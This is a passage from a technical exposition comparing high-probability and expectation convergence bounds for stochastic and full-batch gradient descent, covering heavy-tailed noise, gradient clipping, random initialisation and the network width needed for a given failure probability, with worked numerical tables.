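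For the probability bound, the differences Lⱼ − ℓⱼ are the terms of a martingale. None exceeds SD²/2 in size, because the weights stay within distance D of w*. Azuma–Hoeffding would now apply, but it would give an error of order 1/√k, much worse than the 1/k of the expectation bound. Galli and colleagues do better by using the variance. Given the past, the variance of each difference is at most SD²/2 times Lⱼ, so the noise dies out as the gap closes. A Bernstein-type inequality, which takes account of the variance as well as the size of the terms, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

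$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(L_j-\ell_j) \le \frac12\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}L_j + \frac23\,SD^2\ln\frac1\delta.$$

Moving half of the sum to the left-hand side and dividing by k gives the bound (1 + (4/3)ln(1/δ))·SD²/k from the previous section.

The table compares this with what Markov's inequality extracts from the expectation bound. Both columns are in units of SD²/k.

| Failure probability δ | Markov's inequality, 1/(2δ) | Direct proof, 1 + (4/3)ln(1/δ) |
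|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 10.2 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 19.4 |

Markov's inequality gives a slightly better bound than the direct proof when the failure probability δ is above about 14%, and a much worse one when δ is tiny. Both bounds are proportional to 1/k, so the ratio between them is also the ratio between the numbers of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Reducing the failure probability from 1% to one in a million takes 2.7 times as many steps by the direct proof and 10,000 times as many by Markov's inequality.

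The theorem also covers some learning rates that adapt during training, such as the stochastic Polyak step, which divides the gap on the current example by the squared length of that example's gradient. This step requires knowing the minimum loss on each example, which is often zero, but not S. With it, the constant in front of the logarithmic term is 4 instead of 1.

If no weights fit every example exactly, some noise remains even at the minimum. Galli and colleagues then prove a bound of

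$$8\left(2+\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}\right)\frac{SD^2}{k} + 98\,\sigma_* D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{k}},$$

where σ₊ measures the noise at the minimum, written σ with a star in the formula. The dependence on δ is still logarithmic, but the assumptions are no longer the same for both kinds of bound. Expectation bounds typically need only a finite variance at the minimum, whereas this proof needs the noise there to have tails as light as a Gaussian's.

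### Strongly convex losses and runs that never move

If the average loss is also strongly convex, the mean gap falls exponentially. Let κ = S/μ, which is the condition number. With η = 1/S, the mean gap after k steps is at most (SD²/2)(1 − 1/κ)ᵏ. For the probability bound, Galli and colleagues prove a whole family, with one member for each p between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\left(L_k \le \delta^{-p}\,\frac{SD^2}{2}\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{pk}\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

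The bound with p = 1 is Markov's inequality applied to the mean. The others come from applying that inequality to the gap raised to the power 1/p. A smaller p weakens the dependence on δ but slows the exponential decay by the same factor.

At this learning rate, choosing p below 1 never improves the guarantee. The bound equals SD²/2 times the p-th power of (1 − 1/κ)ᵏ/δ. When this ratio is below 1, p = 1 gives the smallest bound. When it is above 1, the bound for every p exceeds SD²/2, which the gap can never exceed anyway. Lowering p is a better tradeoff at smaller learning rates. At η = 0.1/S and a large κ, choosing p = 1/2 replaces 1/δ with 1/√δ and slows the decay by only about 5%.

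A matching lower bound shows that the trade-off between the decay rate and the dependence on δ is unavoidable. For any p and any decay rate a greater than −p ln(1 − 1/κ), there is a problem on which the bound δ⁻ᵖ·L₀·exp(−ak) fails for some k and δ. Therefore, no bound that holds for every k and δ can both decay exponentially in k and depend on δ only through powers of ln(1/δ).

The problem behind this result has a single weight, w. Each example's loss is either flat (zero everywhere) or Sw²/2. Suppose κ = 10, so that an example is flat with probability 0.9. A flat example has zero gradient, so it leaves the weight unchanged at any learning rate. With η = 1/S, any other example moves the weight to the minimum in one step. After k steps, a run has either reached the minimum or never moved, and the probability that it never moved is 0.9ᵏ. Galli and colleagues call this second outcome the "lazy"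 event.

More than half the runs finish within seven steps. After 44 steps the mean loss is about 1% of its initial value, and all of it comes from the 1% of runs that have never moved. At this point, a bound with failure probability δ = 1% can guarantee zero loss, but for δ = 0.5% the best possible guarantee is still the full initial loss.

However, reducing the chance of a lazy run to one in a million takes 132 steps, only three times as many as reducing it to 1%. This agrees with the logarithmic increase in steps described in the previous section for exponentially falling means.

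Galli and colleagues extend the exponential bound to some non-convex losses as well. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which keeps the inequality between the squared gradient and the gap but drops convexity. They also assume that every minimiser of the average loss minimises the loss on each example. With η = μ/(5S²), the gap is then at most

$$\frac{L_0}{\sqrt\delta}\left(1-\frac{1}{5\kappa^2}\right)^{k/2}$$

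with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem needs the condition at all possible weights. For a wide network, proofs usually establish it only near the starting weights, and SGD may leave that region, a problem for the later section on the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Noise with heavy tails

The logarithmic bounds above require noise that vanishes at the minimum or has light tails. With heavy-tailed noise, very large gradient errors are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution, and a bound that grows as a power of 1/δ can be unavoidable.

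A finite variance is not enough to prevent this. Sadiev constructs strongly convex problems with bounded variance on which SGD with a constant learning rate needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu r\sqrt{\delta}}$$

steps to come within distance r of the minimum with probability 1 − δ. By this bound, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the steps by ten. Markov's inequality would multiply them by about a hundred, and Fatkhullin and colleagues note that Sadiev's lower bound is not tight.

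Their own lower bound uses noise with infinite variance, drawn from symmetric α-stable distributions with α between 1 and 2. The chance that this noise exceeds a large value y is roughly proportional to y to the power −α. A sum of such terms with fixed coefficients has the same distribution as a single term, apart from its scale. With α = 1.5, averaging 1,000 terms shrinks the noise by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for Gaussian noise, and the average has tails as heavy as a single term's.

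The loss in their construction is a straight downhill line that curves into a flat floor. Once the user has fixed the coefficients and δ, the construction sets the slope so low that, with probability at least δ, the noise in the output is at least twice the total progress the gradients could have made. The weight then ends farther from the minimum than it began. For δ up to 1/8, the gap after k gradients is at least

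$$\frac{D}{2k^{1-1/\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{4\alpha\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

with probability at least δ, in units that fix the scale of the noise.

This applies to every method whose output is the starting point minus a combination of the observed gradients with coefficients fixed in advance. These methods include SGD with predetermined learning rates, whether it returns its last weights or the average of its weights over the run. They also include the standard forms of heavy-ball momentum and Nesterov's acceleration, which reuse earlier steps to speed up training.

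An expectation bound does not show the weakness. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that when the weights are confined to a bounded region, the mean gap of plain SGD falls at the best rate any method using only gradients can achieve. The lower bound needs an unbounded weight, so the two theorems cover slightly different problems, but they suggest that a method can be optimal on average and still do badly in its worst 1% of runs.

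### Clipping and batching

The lower bound does not apply to gradient clipping, because its coefficients depend on the observed gradients. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. A single extreme example can then move the weights only a limited distance, so concentration inequalities for martingales apply again. Clipping also introduces bias, because the mean of the clipped gradient is no longer the true gradient. For this reason, τ must not be too small.

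Liu (2026), in *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, balances the two effects for convex losses whose true gradients have length at most G. The noise needs only a finite moment of order α, with α above 1 and at most 2, and σ is its scale. For a run of k steps the threshold is

$$\tau = \max\left\{2G,\; \sigma\left(\frac{k}{\ln(3/\delta)}\right)^{1/\alpha}\right\},$$

and the learning rate falls linearly over the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leading term in the gap of the final weights is then a constant times

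$$\sigma D\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{k}\right)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

For this class of losses, a known lower bound shows that no method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, so some logarithmic dependence is unavoidable. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) also gives upper and lower bounds for clipped SGD that match up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

When α is close to 1.5, cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of steps by about 100 in the lower bound for plain SGD, but by only 1.5 in the bound for clipped SGD. Clipping also reduces the dependence on δ to powers of ln(1/δ) in the strongly convex setting that Sadiev studies.

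However, Liu's threshold contains δ, so the bounds for different values of δ describe different algorithms and cannot be integrated to bound the mean.

Batching is a simpler remedy, but it works only for light-tailed noise. Zhu and colleagues divide N examples into batches of H, keep the weights fixed while they average the gradients of a batch, and then make one update. Averaging reduces the squared noise by a factor of about H. The crude worst-case treatment of the cross term, which failed for single examples, is now good enough because the floor it leaves also shrinks by a factor of H. With η = 1/(2S) and 4κ ln N updates, the final gap is at most

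$$\frac{L_0}{N} + \frac{16c^2\kappa\sigma^2}{\mu N}\,\ln N\,\ln\frac{2dN}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of weights and c is a universal constant. For κ = 10 and a million examples, this means about 550 updates with 1,800 examples each.

Neither the learning rate nor the batch size depends on δ, so the bound holds for one algorithm at every δ, and integrating it over δ gives a bound on the mean. The proof requires the length of the noise to have a Gaussian-like tail. Batching alone would not solve the problem that α-stable noise causes for SGD, because a batch average is still a combination of the noise terms with fixed coefficients.

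Between light tails and infinite variance there are distributions such as the lognormal, whose moments are all finite but whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under $\beta$-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, study this range for smooth non-convex losses and bound the squared gradients along the run. Their bound contains the factor

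$$\exp\left(2\,(\ln(k/\delta))^{1/\beta}\right),$$

where β > 1 describes the tail and a smaller β allows heavier noise. The factor grows faster than any power of ln(1/δ) but more slowly than any power of 1/δ. With β = 2 and 10,000 steps, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% roughly triples it. Clipping leaves this factor unchanged, although it lets the proof drop a limit on the size of the true gradients and another on the learning rate.

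It is unclear which of these cases describes real networks. Tong and colleagues cite a 2019 study that modelled minibatch noise as α-stable, a 2023 study that rejected such power-law tails, and a 2024 study that defended the α-stable model. With a finite training set, the noise at any given weights takes only finitely many values, so its variance is finite. But the largest value may be so big that a theorem for bounded noise gives a useless guarantee. A theorem that uses a description of the noise's tail can then give a better one.

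## Why a random starting point makes the probability bound hard to prove

With full-batch gradient descent, the starting weights are the only source of randomness, so a proof has two steps. The first is to find a deterministic condition on the starting weights that guarantees success. The second, harder step is to bound the probability that randomly drawn weights satisfy this condition.

### A condition on a single starting point

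Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives such a condition for any nonnegative loss L with continuous second derivatives. Let w₀ be the starting weights, and consider the ball of radius r around them. Define

$$\alpha(w_0,r)=\inf_{\|w-w_0\|\le r,\;L(w)\neq 0}\frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|^2}{L(w)}.$$

This number measures how steep the loss is inside the ball. At every point there, the squared length of the gradient is at least α times the loss, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition from the previous section restricted to a ball. If α is positive, the ball contains no local minimum or saddle point with positive loss, because the gradient would be zero there. The condition is that, for some r > 0,

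$$4L(w_0) < r^2\,\alpha(w_0,r).$$

Chatterjee writes f for the loss and x for the weights. If the condition holds, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate never leaves the ball and converges to a point where the loss is zero. The existence of such a point is part of the conclusion, not an assumption.

The argument is simplest for gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. The weights move at speed ‖∇L‖ and the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², so √L falls at rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L). Inside the ball, this rate is at least √α/2 times the speed. Every unit of distance therefore lowers √L by at least √α/2. Since √L cannot fall below zero, the path inside the ball has length at most

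$$2\sqrt{L(w_0)/\alpha} < r.$$

The path cannot leave the ball, because it would first have to travel a distance r inside it, which is impossible. The steepness bound therefore holds at all times, so the loss at time t is at most exp(−αt)·L(w₀).

Gradient descent takes steps of positive length, so it might jump over the ball's boundary. Chatterjee limits η so that no step from inside the ball is longer than r, and so that each step achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the decrease given by the linear approximation, for some small c. If the first k points lie in the ball, the distance travelled up to the next point is at most 2√(L(w₀)/α)/(1 − c). This is still below r if c is small enough, so the next point lies in the ball too.

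The two-valley loss ¼(w² − 1)² from earlier shows how much stricter the condition is than convergence requires. The ratio of squared gradient to loss is 4w², so for a positive start α(w₀, r) = 4(w₀ − r)² whenever r is below w₀. The best choice is r = w₀/2, which reduces the condition to w₀² lying between 2/3 and 2. A standard Gaussian start, positive or negative, satisfies this with probability 26%. Gradient flow reaches a minimum from every start except w = 0, so it succeeds with probability 1.

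### What the random draw has to satisfy

For a random start, the condition gives

$$\Pr(\text{training succeeds}) \ge \Pr\left(4L(w_0)<r^2\alpha(w_0,r)\right),$$

provided that one learning rate is small enough for all the starts counted on the right. This needs checking because the permitted learning rate depends on the derivatives of the loss in the ball, and so on the draw.

With squared error, Chatterjee bounds the steepness by the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. Let λ be the lowest value that this eigenvalue takes anywhere in the ball. For the loss L = ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², α is at least 2λ, so it is enough that

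$$\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 < r^2\lambda$$

at the start. The left-hand side is easy to control, since it involves only the initial outputs. The right-hand side is harder because λ depends on weights that the network does not have yet.

### A bound at every point of the ball

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the Gram matrix of a two-layer network at its starting weights is likely to be from its expected value. But λ is a minimum over infinitely many points, so the same approach would need a union bound over infinitely many events, which gives no useful bound.

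A standard remedy is to cover the ball with finitely many small balls and apply the union bound to their centres, but this takes too many balls. A network with m neurons and d inputs has md hidden weights, and covering a ball in md dimensions with balls of half the radius takes at least 2^(md) of them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure chance at one centre by a quantity of order exp(−2mt²), where t is the permitted error in an entry. For the sum of these bounds over all centres to be small, t² must exceed about 0.35d. When d is 3 or more, t is then larger than 1, which is useless because the entries are at most 1 in size for inputs of length one. Adding neurons doesn't help, because the number of hidden weights grows in proportion.

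Du and colleagues avoid this with a property of ReLU networks. When gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, the Gram matrix depends on them only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If a neuron's weights move by less than R, it can change state on an input x of length one only if its initial weights satisfy |wᵣ(0)·x| < R. For Gaussian weights, the chance of this is at most 0.8R. With R = 0.01, at most 0.8% of neurons on average can change state on a given input. This condition involves only the initial weights, which are independent, but it covers all the weights each neuron can reach by moving less than R.

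Proofs for deeper networks also use bounds that cover a whole neighbourhood. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves bounds that hold simultaneously for all matrices in a bounded set, with probability at least 1 − δ. One step of the proof requires a width that grows only as the cube of ln(m/δ) but as the 22nd power of the number of layers, so doubling the depth multiplies the required width by about four million.

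### Weights that depend on the whole draw

It might seem easier to study only the points that gradient descent visits. After one step, the weights of neuron r in the network of Du and colleagues are

$$w_r(1)=w_r(0)-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)\,a_r x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w_r(0)\cdot x_i\ge 0\}.$$

The output f(xᵢ) depends on all m neurons, so each neuron's new weights depend on the entire initialisation. The Gram matrix after this step is still an average over neurons, but its terms are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The martingale inequalities used for SGD don't help either, because they rely on fresh mean-zero noise at each step, and gradient descent has no randomness after the initial draw.

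Dependence of this kind can destroy concentration. For example, if a unit vector u is fixed before drawing 100 Gaussian vectors gᵢ with 200 independent standard coordinates each, the average of (gᵢ·u)² has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.14. But choosing u after seeing the vectors can make the average exactly zero, because 100 vectors cannot span 200 dimensions, so some direction is perpendicular to them all. The weights that gradient descent produces also depend on the draw. The algorithm isn't designed to find such a direction, but a proof has to rule out that it does.

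The bound over the whole ball solves the problem by covering every possible choice. Another solution comes from phase retrieval, the task of recovering an unknown vector from the squares of its inner products with random measurement vectors. Every iterate there depends on all of the random data. For each measurement, *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017) introduces a second run of gradient descent that leaves that measurement out. The second run is independent of the omitted vector, so concentration inequalities apply to the pair. The proof then shows that the second run stays close to the original. These extra runs are used only in the proof.

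*Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (2018) uses leave-one-out arguments for phase retrieval from a random start. One of its theorems requires the start to be independent of the data and the length of the unknown vector to be known. In practice the length must be estimated from the same data, so the start depends on the data too.

### Staying close while the loss falls

The proof also seems circular. The loss keeps falling because the weights stay near their start, where the Gram matrix is well behaved, and the weights stay there only because the loss falls fast enough for the steps to shrink.

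Du and colleagues resolve this circularity by comparing two distances, R and R′. As long as every neuron stays within R of its starting point, the smallest eigenvalue remains large enough for the loss to fall exponentially. As long as the loss falls exponentially, no neuron moves farther than R′. If R′ is less than R, neither property can fail first, so both always hold. Chatterjee's argument about leaving the ball has the same structure, with r in place of R and the path length in place of R′.

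The initial draw decides whether R′ is below R, so this argument needs no union bound over steps.

With minibatches, the weights may leave the ball at any step. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, extend Chatterjee's theorem to SGD from a fixed start by adding up the chances of leaving at each step. They assume that the variance of the gradient noise is at most proportional to the loss, and that the loss exceeds some positive level throughout the outer shell of the ball. The chance of leaving at step k then falls geometrically in k, and the total is at most δ if the initial loss is small enough. The required initial loss depends on δ, and an ordinary random initialisation may not give a loss that small.

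### One bad example or one bad sign

If no neuron is active on some training input at the start, the network's gradient at that input is zero. The Gram matrix then has a row of zeros, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero regardless of the other inputs. Each neuron is inactive on a given input with probability 1/2. By the union bound, the chance that this failure occurs for at least one of 100 inputs is at most 9.8% with 10 neurons and at most 0.01% with 20.

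This failure needs all the neurons to be inactive at once, so adding neurons makes it less likely. But a condition that every neuron or weight must satisfy separately becomes less likely to hold as the network grows. If each of 1,000 independent weights satisfies it with probability 99%, the probability that they all do is about 0.004%. This is why Du and colleagues limit the fraction of neurons that can switch instead of forbidding any to switch.

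In deeper networks, the gradient with respect to the first layer contains products of later weights. If the weights have mixed signs, these products can cancel, and the steepness bound no longer holds. For networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, Chatterjee rules out cancellation by starting with zero weights in the first layer, positive weights in the other hidden layers, and large positive output weights. The network can be narrow, but the training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions.

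A zero first layer makes the initial output zero, so the initial loss does not depend on the output weights. Large output weights then help because the steepness bound grows roughly with their square. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes a·u·x and is trained on the input 1 with target 1. The loss is (1 − au)², which equals 1 at the starting point u = 0, a = A for every A. The ratio of squared gradient to loss is 4(a² + u²), so α is 4(A − r)². With r = A/2, the condition holds whenever A is above 2.

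With this start, the convergence theorem has no failure probability. Chatterjee also derives a result for ordinary Gaussian weights, but the proof guarantees only a probability that is exponentially small in the number of weights beyond the first layer.

In small experiments with two hidden layers of five neurons, the loss fell exponentially from the positive start, while standard Gaussian starts did not consistently reach zero training error. When Chatterjee restricted the Gaussian draws to a range of positive values, they did almost as well as the positive start. With ten neurons per layer, the standard Gaussian starts improved but could still be noticeably slower. Each curve averages only five runs on synthetic data, but the results suggest that mixed signs slow training in small networks as well as complicating the proof.

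### Is the probability bound harder than the expectation bound?

Proving an expectation bound involves the same difficulties, because if the mean loss tends to zero, Markov's inequality implies that most starting draws succeed. A high-probability bound is harder to prove only when it has to improve on the one from Markov's inequality, for example by replacing 1/δ with ln(1/δ).

The expectation form is harder in one respect, because it also requires a bound on the loss from failed draws. Chatterjee's theorem gives no bound for a start that violates the condition, and the theorem of Du and colleagues gives none for a draw outside the good event. In the two-valley example with a fixed learning rate, failed draws were rare but made the mean loss tend to infinity.

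The proof by An and Lu contains a bound on a mean, but it has the same gap. They show that

$$\mathbb E\left[L_k\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the run has stayed in the ball}\}\right]$$

falls exponentially. The indicator replaces the loss of every escaped run by zero, so the bound does not limit the mean over all runs.

### When the rate of convergence is random

Even if every run succeeds, the mean and the typical loss can behave very differently. The rate α in Chatterjee's theorem depends on the starting weights, so it varies from draw to draw. Suppose for illustration that a run's loss at time t is exactly exp(−αt), with α uniform between 0 and 1. Every run then converges exponentially except one with α exactly 0, which has probability zero. The mean is

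$$\mathbb E[e^{-\alpha t}]=\int_0^1 e^{-\alpha t}\,d\alpha=\frac{1-e^{-t}}{t},$$

which falls only like 1/t.

| Time t | Mean loss | Median loss | Level met with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2·10⁻²² | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 7·10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.00005 |

At time 100, the slowest 1% of draws contribute 63% of the mean, and the slowest 5% contribute more than 99%. The lazy SGD runs in the previous section similarly dominated the mean, but here the slowness comes from the starting point and lasts for the whole run.

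With probability 1 − δ, the loss at time t is at most exp(−δt). For any fixed δ, this bound eventually falls far below the mean loss, so in this example the probability guarantee becomes the stronger one. But a smaller δ requires more time. Reaching a loss of 0.01 takes 460 units of time for δ = 1% and 4,600 for δ = 0.1%.

The mean depends on how many draws have rates near zero. If α were uniform between 0.1 and 1, the mean at time 100 would be about 5·10⁻⁷ instead of 0.01. The theorem of Du and colleagues has a single rate for the whole good event because it counts draws with too small an eigenvalue as failures. This gives an exponential bound, but the slow runs are then included in the failure probability δ, and the theorem doesn't bound their loss.

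### Theorems that average over the starting weights

Some theorems bound the expected error over random initialisations, but they need an extra device to control the failed draws. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, Kohler (2025) estimates an unknown function from n noisy examples and, after training, caps the absolute value of the predictions at a constant times ln n. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of many small parallel subnetworks. The output weights start at zero, and the inner weights start at random values.

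Kohler bounds the mean squared distance between the truncated network and the true function, averaged over the data and the starting weights. It is at most a constant times

$$n^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d}+\gamma}$$

for any γ > 0, where d is the input dimension and p measures the smoothness of the function. Apart from γ, this is the best possible rate for such functions.

The proof uses the earlier conversion for bounded losses, E[error] ≤ ε + δB. Truncation caps B at 4c²(ln n)², where c is the constant in the cut-off. The good event fails with probability δ of order 1/n², so failed draws add only about (ln n)²/n² to the mean. With n = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, B is about 190 and failed draws add about 0.0002.

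To make failure so rare, Kohler uses a very large number of subnetworks. The probability that a random subnetwork's inner weights are close enough to a given useful set is some negative power of n. If the number of subnetworks is at least √n times the reciprocal of this probability, the chance that all of them miss is at most exp(−√n), or about 2·10⁻¹⁴ for n = 1,000. Gradient descent then only has to find suitable output weights for the useful subnetworks.

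The size of the network is polynomial in n with a huge exponent. For a single input and p = 1, the number of subnetworks must grow faster than n¹⁸⁶. Kohler notes that the same rate holds if gradient descent trains only the output weights. The theorem therefore depends on the network starting with good inner weights rather than on gradient descent finding them.

Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, call this "representation guessing". They prove that the expected error tends to zero as the number of examples grows, and note that one initialisation is enough because a wide network already contains many independent attempts. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, extend the rate to observations whose dependence fades exponentially over time. They again use a single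 initialisation and truncated predictions. They need fewer subnetworks, but the number is still impractical, with an exponent of 106 for a single input and p = 1.

*Overall error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Jentzen and Welti, 2020) combines bounded output with restarts. The targets lie between 0 and 1, and the network clips its output to the same range, so no failed run can have an error above 1. The procedure trains K networks from independent starting weights drawn uniformly from a cube. It then selects the candidate weights inside the cube that have the lowest error on a separate set of examples.

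Their bound on the expected error has three terms, for the limits of the architecture, the finite number of examples and imperfect optimisation. Only the optimisation term depends on K, and it falls like

$$K^{-1/(2H(q+1)^2)},$$

where H is the number of layers of weights and q is the size of the largest layer. For one hidden layer and a largest layer of 10 neurons, the exponent is −1/484. Halving the term would take about 5·10¹⁴⁵ times as many restarts. Even in the most favourable cube that the theorem allows, the term falls below 1, the largest possible error, only after more than 10¹⁵⁹⁰ restarts.

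The bound is so weak because the proof, in the words of Jentzen and Welti, "only exploits random initialisation". The candidates include the starting weights, and with enough draws one of these will be close to a good network, so the theorem would remain true even if the gradient steps did not improve the weights.

Clipping could also turn the theorem of Du and colleagues into an expectation bound. They assume that every target lies between −C and C for some constant C. Clipping the trained network's predictions to this range cannot increase their error, and it limits the mean squared error over the training examples to 4C² on any failed draw. On good draws the error falls exponentially with the number of steps, so the expected error is at most an exponentially falling term plus 4C²δ. For C = 1 and δ = 1%, the second term is 0.04. Longer training does not reduce this term, because under their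 theorem a smaller δ requires a wider network.

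## How greater width lowers the failure probability

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires a wider network for a smaller failure probability. Suppose that the width satisfies

$$m \ge C\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

for a constant C that the theorem leaves unspecified. Gradient descent with a learning rate of order λ₀/n² then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f_k(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 \le \left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\right)^k \sum_{i=1}^n \left(f_0(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

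at every step k. Here fₖ is the network after k steps, n is the number of training examples, and λ₀ is a number that depends only on the inputs. Because of the cube, cutting δ by a factor of ten takes a network a thousand times as wide. A later proof for the same network and the same training procedure needs only a logarithmic increase.

### The Gram matrix and its smallest eigenvalue

The theorem assumes inputs of length one and trains only the hidden weights. The entry of the Gram matrix H for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is then their inner product times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. With very small steps, the vector e of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ follows

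$$\frac{de}{dt} = -H e,$$

so the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t) as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2.

As the width grows, the fraction of active neurons approaches a probability. A Gaussian weight vector is active on both of two inputs at angle ψ with probability (π − ψ)/(2π), so H at the starting weights approaches the fixed matrix

$$H^\infty_{ij} = \frac{\pi-\psi_{ij}}{2\pi}\,\cos\psi_{ij}.$$

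The number λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. The diagonal entries all equal 1/2, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed their average, so λ₀ is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 when the inputs are orthogonal.

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. A neuron's gradient at input xᵢ, as a function of the neuron's weights w, jumps where w·xᵢ = 0. Because no two inputs are parallel, each input has some points where its gradient jumps and the others do not. A zero eigenvalue would require a nontrivial linear combination of the n gradients to vanish everywhere, which these jumps make impossible.

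However, λ₀ can be very small. It is 0.5 for two inputs at a right angle, but about 0.0029 for two inputs one degree apart. Since the required width is proportional to 1/λ₀⁴, the second pair requires a network more than 900 million times as wide as the first.

### Where the three factors of 1/δ come from

The Gram matrix must first be close to H^∞ at the starting weights. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the n² entries, every entry is within 4√(ln(n/δ)/m) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. The error of the whole matrix is at most n times as large, and it is below λ₀/4 if

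$$m \ge 256\,\frac{n^2}{\lambda_0^2}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta}.$$

This step is cheap in δ. For n = 1,000, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the required width by only 50%.

The matrix must also stay close to H^∞ while the weights move. If no neuron moves farther than R, a given neuron can switch on or off on a given input with probability at most 0.8R, as the previous section explained. An entry of H involves two inputs, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average. The changes of all n² entries therefore add up to at most 1.6n²R on average, and by Markov's inequality their sum is at most

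$$\frac{1.6\,n^2R}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof needs this to be below λ₀/4, so R can be at most about 0.16δλ₀/n². A smaller δ therefore leaves the neurons less room to move.

How far they do move depends on the width. Let E be the sum of squared errors before training. As long as the error falls at the promised rate, no neuron moves farther than

$$R' = \frac{4\sqrt{nE}}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}.$$

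The trapping argument from the previous section requires R′ to be less than R, which means that m must exceed a constant times

$$\frac{n^5E}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^2}.$$

The distance R′ shrinks only as 1/√m, so halving the allowed radius R requires four times the width. A factor of δ in R therefore becomes a factor of δ⁻² in the required width.

The last factor comes from E, which Markov's inequality bounds by a quantity of order n/δ. Substituting this for E gives n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Each of the three steps fails with probability at most δ, so the total failure probability is at most 3δ, and the constant C absorbs the 3.

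The proof for positive step sizes states the radius R as a constant times λ₀/n², with no factor of δ. But its final inequality holds only if R is also proportional to δ, as in the version for very small steps.

Du and colleagues also prove a theorem for gradient flow on both layers at once. It requires the same width multiplied by log(m/δ). The proof must bound all mn initial inner products between neurons and inputs simultaneously, and because Gaussian tails are light, this adds only the logarithmic factor.

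### Bounds for independent sums

The paper says it uses only the simplest inequalities to keep the proof clean, and predicts that a finer analysis would improve the result. Song and Yang (2019) carried out such an analysis in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They changed the probability estimates but kept the network, the random start, the order of the learning rate and the overall plan of the proof.

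Whether a neuron can switch on a given input depends only on that neuron's own starting weights. The number of neurons that can switch is therefore a sum of m independent terms, each 0 or 1. Markov's inequality makes no use of this independence. Bernstein's inequality does, and shows that a given entry of the Gram matrix changes by 3R or more with probability at most

$$\exp(-mR/10).$$

A union bound over the n² entries then covers the whole matrix. The allowed radius no longer has to shrink with δ, and Song and Yang set it to λ₀/(64n). For n = 1,000 and λ₀ = 1/2, the switching events in their proof have a combined failure probability below 0.1% once the width reaches about 28 million. The rest of the proof requires a far greater width.

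The new radius also has n in the denominator instead of n². Du and colleagues bound the change in the matrix by summing the absolute changes in all n² entries, which gives order n²R. Song and Yang take the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is of order nR and still bounds the change in every eigenvalue.

To bound the initial error, this proof uses the fact that the starting output on each input is a sum of m independent terms with random signs. It cuts off each term at a level that Gaussian weights rarely exceed and applies Bernstein's inequality again. The table compares the two proofs, with constants omitted.

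| Quantity | With Markov's inequality | With bounds for independent sums |
|---|---|---|
| Width needed for a good Gram matrix at the start | n² ln(n/δ)/λ₀² | n² ln(n/δ)/λ₀² |
| Distance R that each neuron may move | δλ₀/n² | λ₀/n |
| Bound on the initial squared error | n/δ | n ln(m/δ) ln²(n/δ) |
| Final width | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | n⁴ ln³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴ |

The logarithmic factor in the final width is ln³(n/δ) in the paper's summary, ln(m/δ)·ln²(n/δ) in the proof, and ln(n/δ) in the formal theorem.

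For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 1/2 and all unspecified constants set to 1, the two conditions require the following widths.

| Failure probability δ | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | n⁴ ln³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6·10²² | 1.25·10¹⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.6·10²⁵ | 2.44·10¹⁶ |
| 0.001 | 1.6·10²⁸ | 4.22·10¹⁶ |
| One in a million | 1.6·10³⁷ | 1.42·10¹⁷ |

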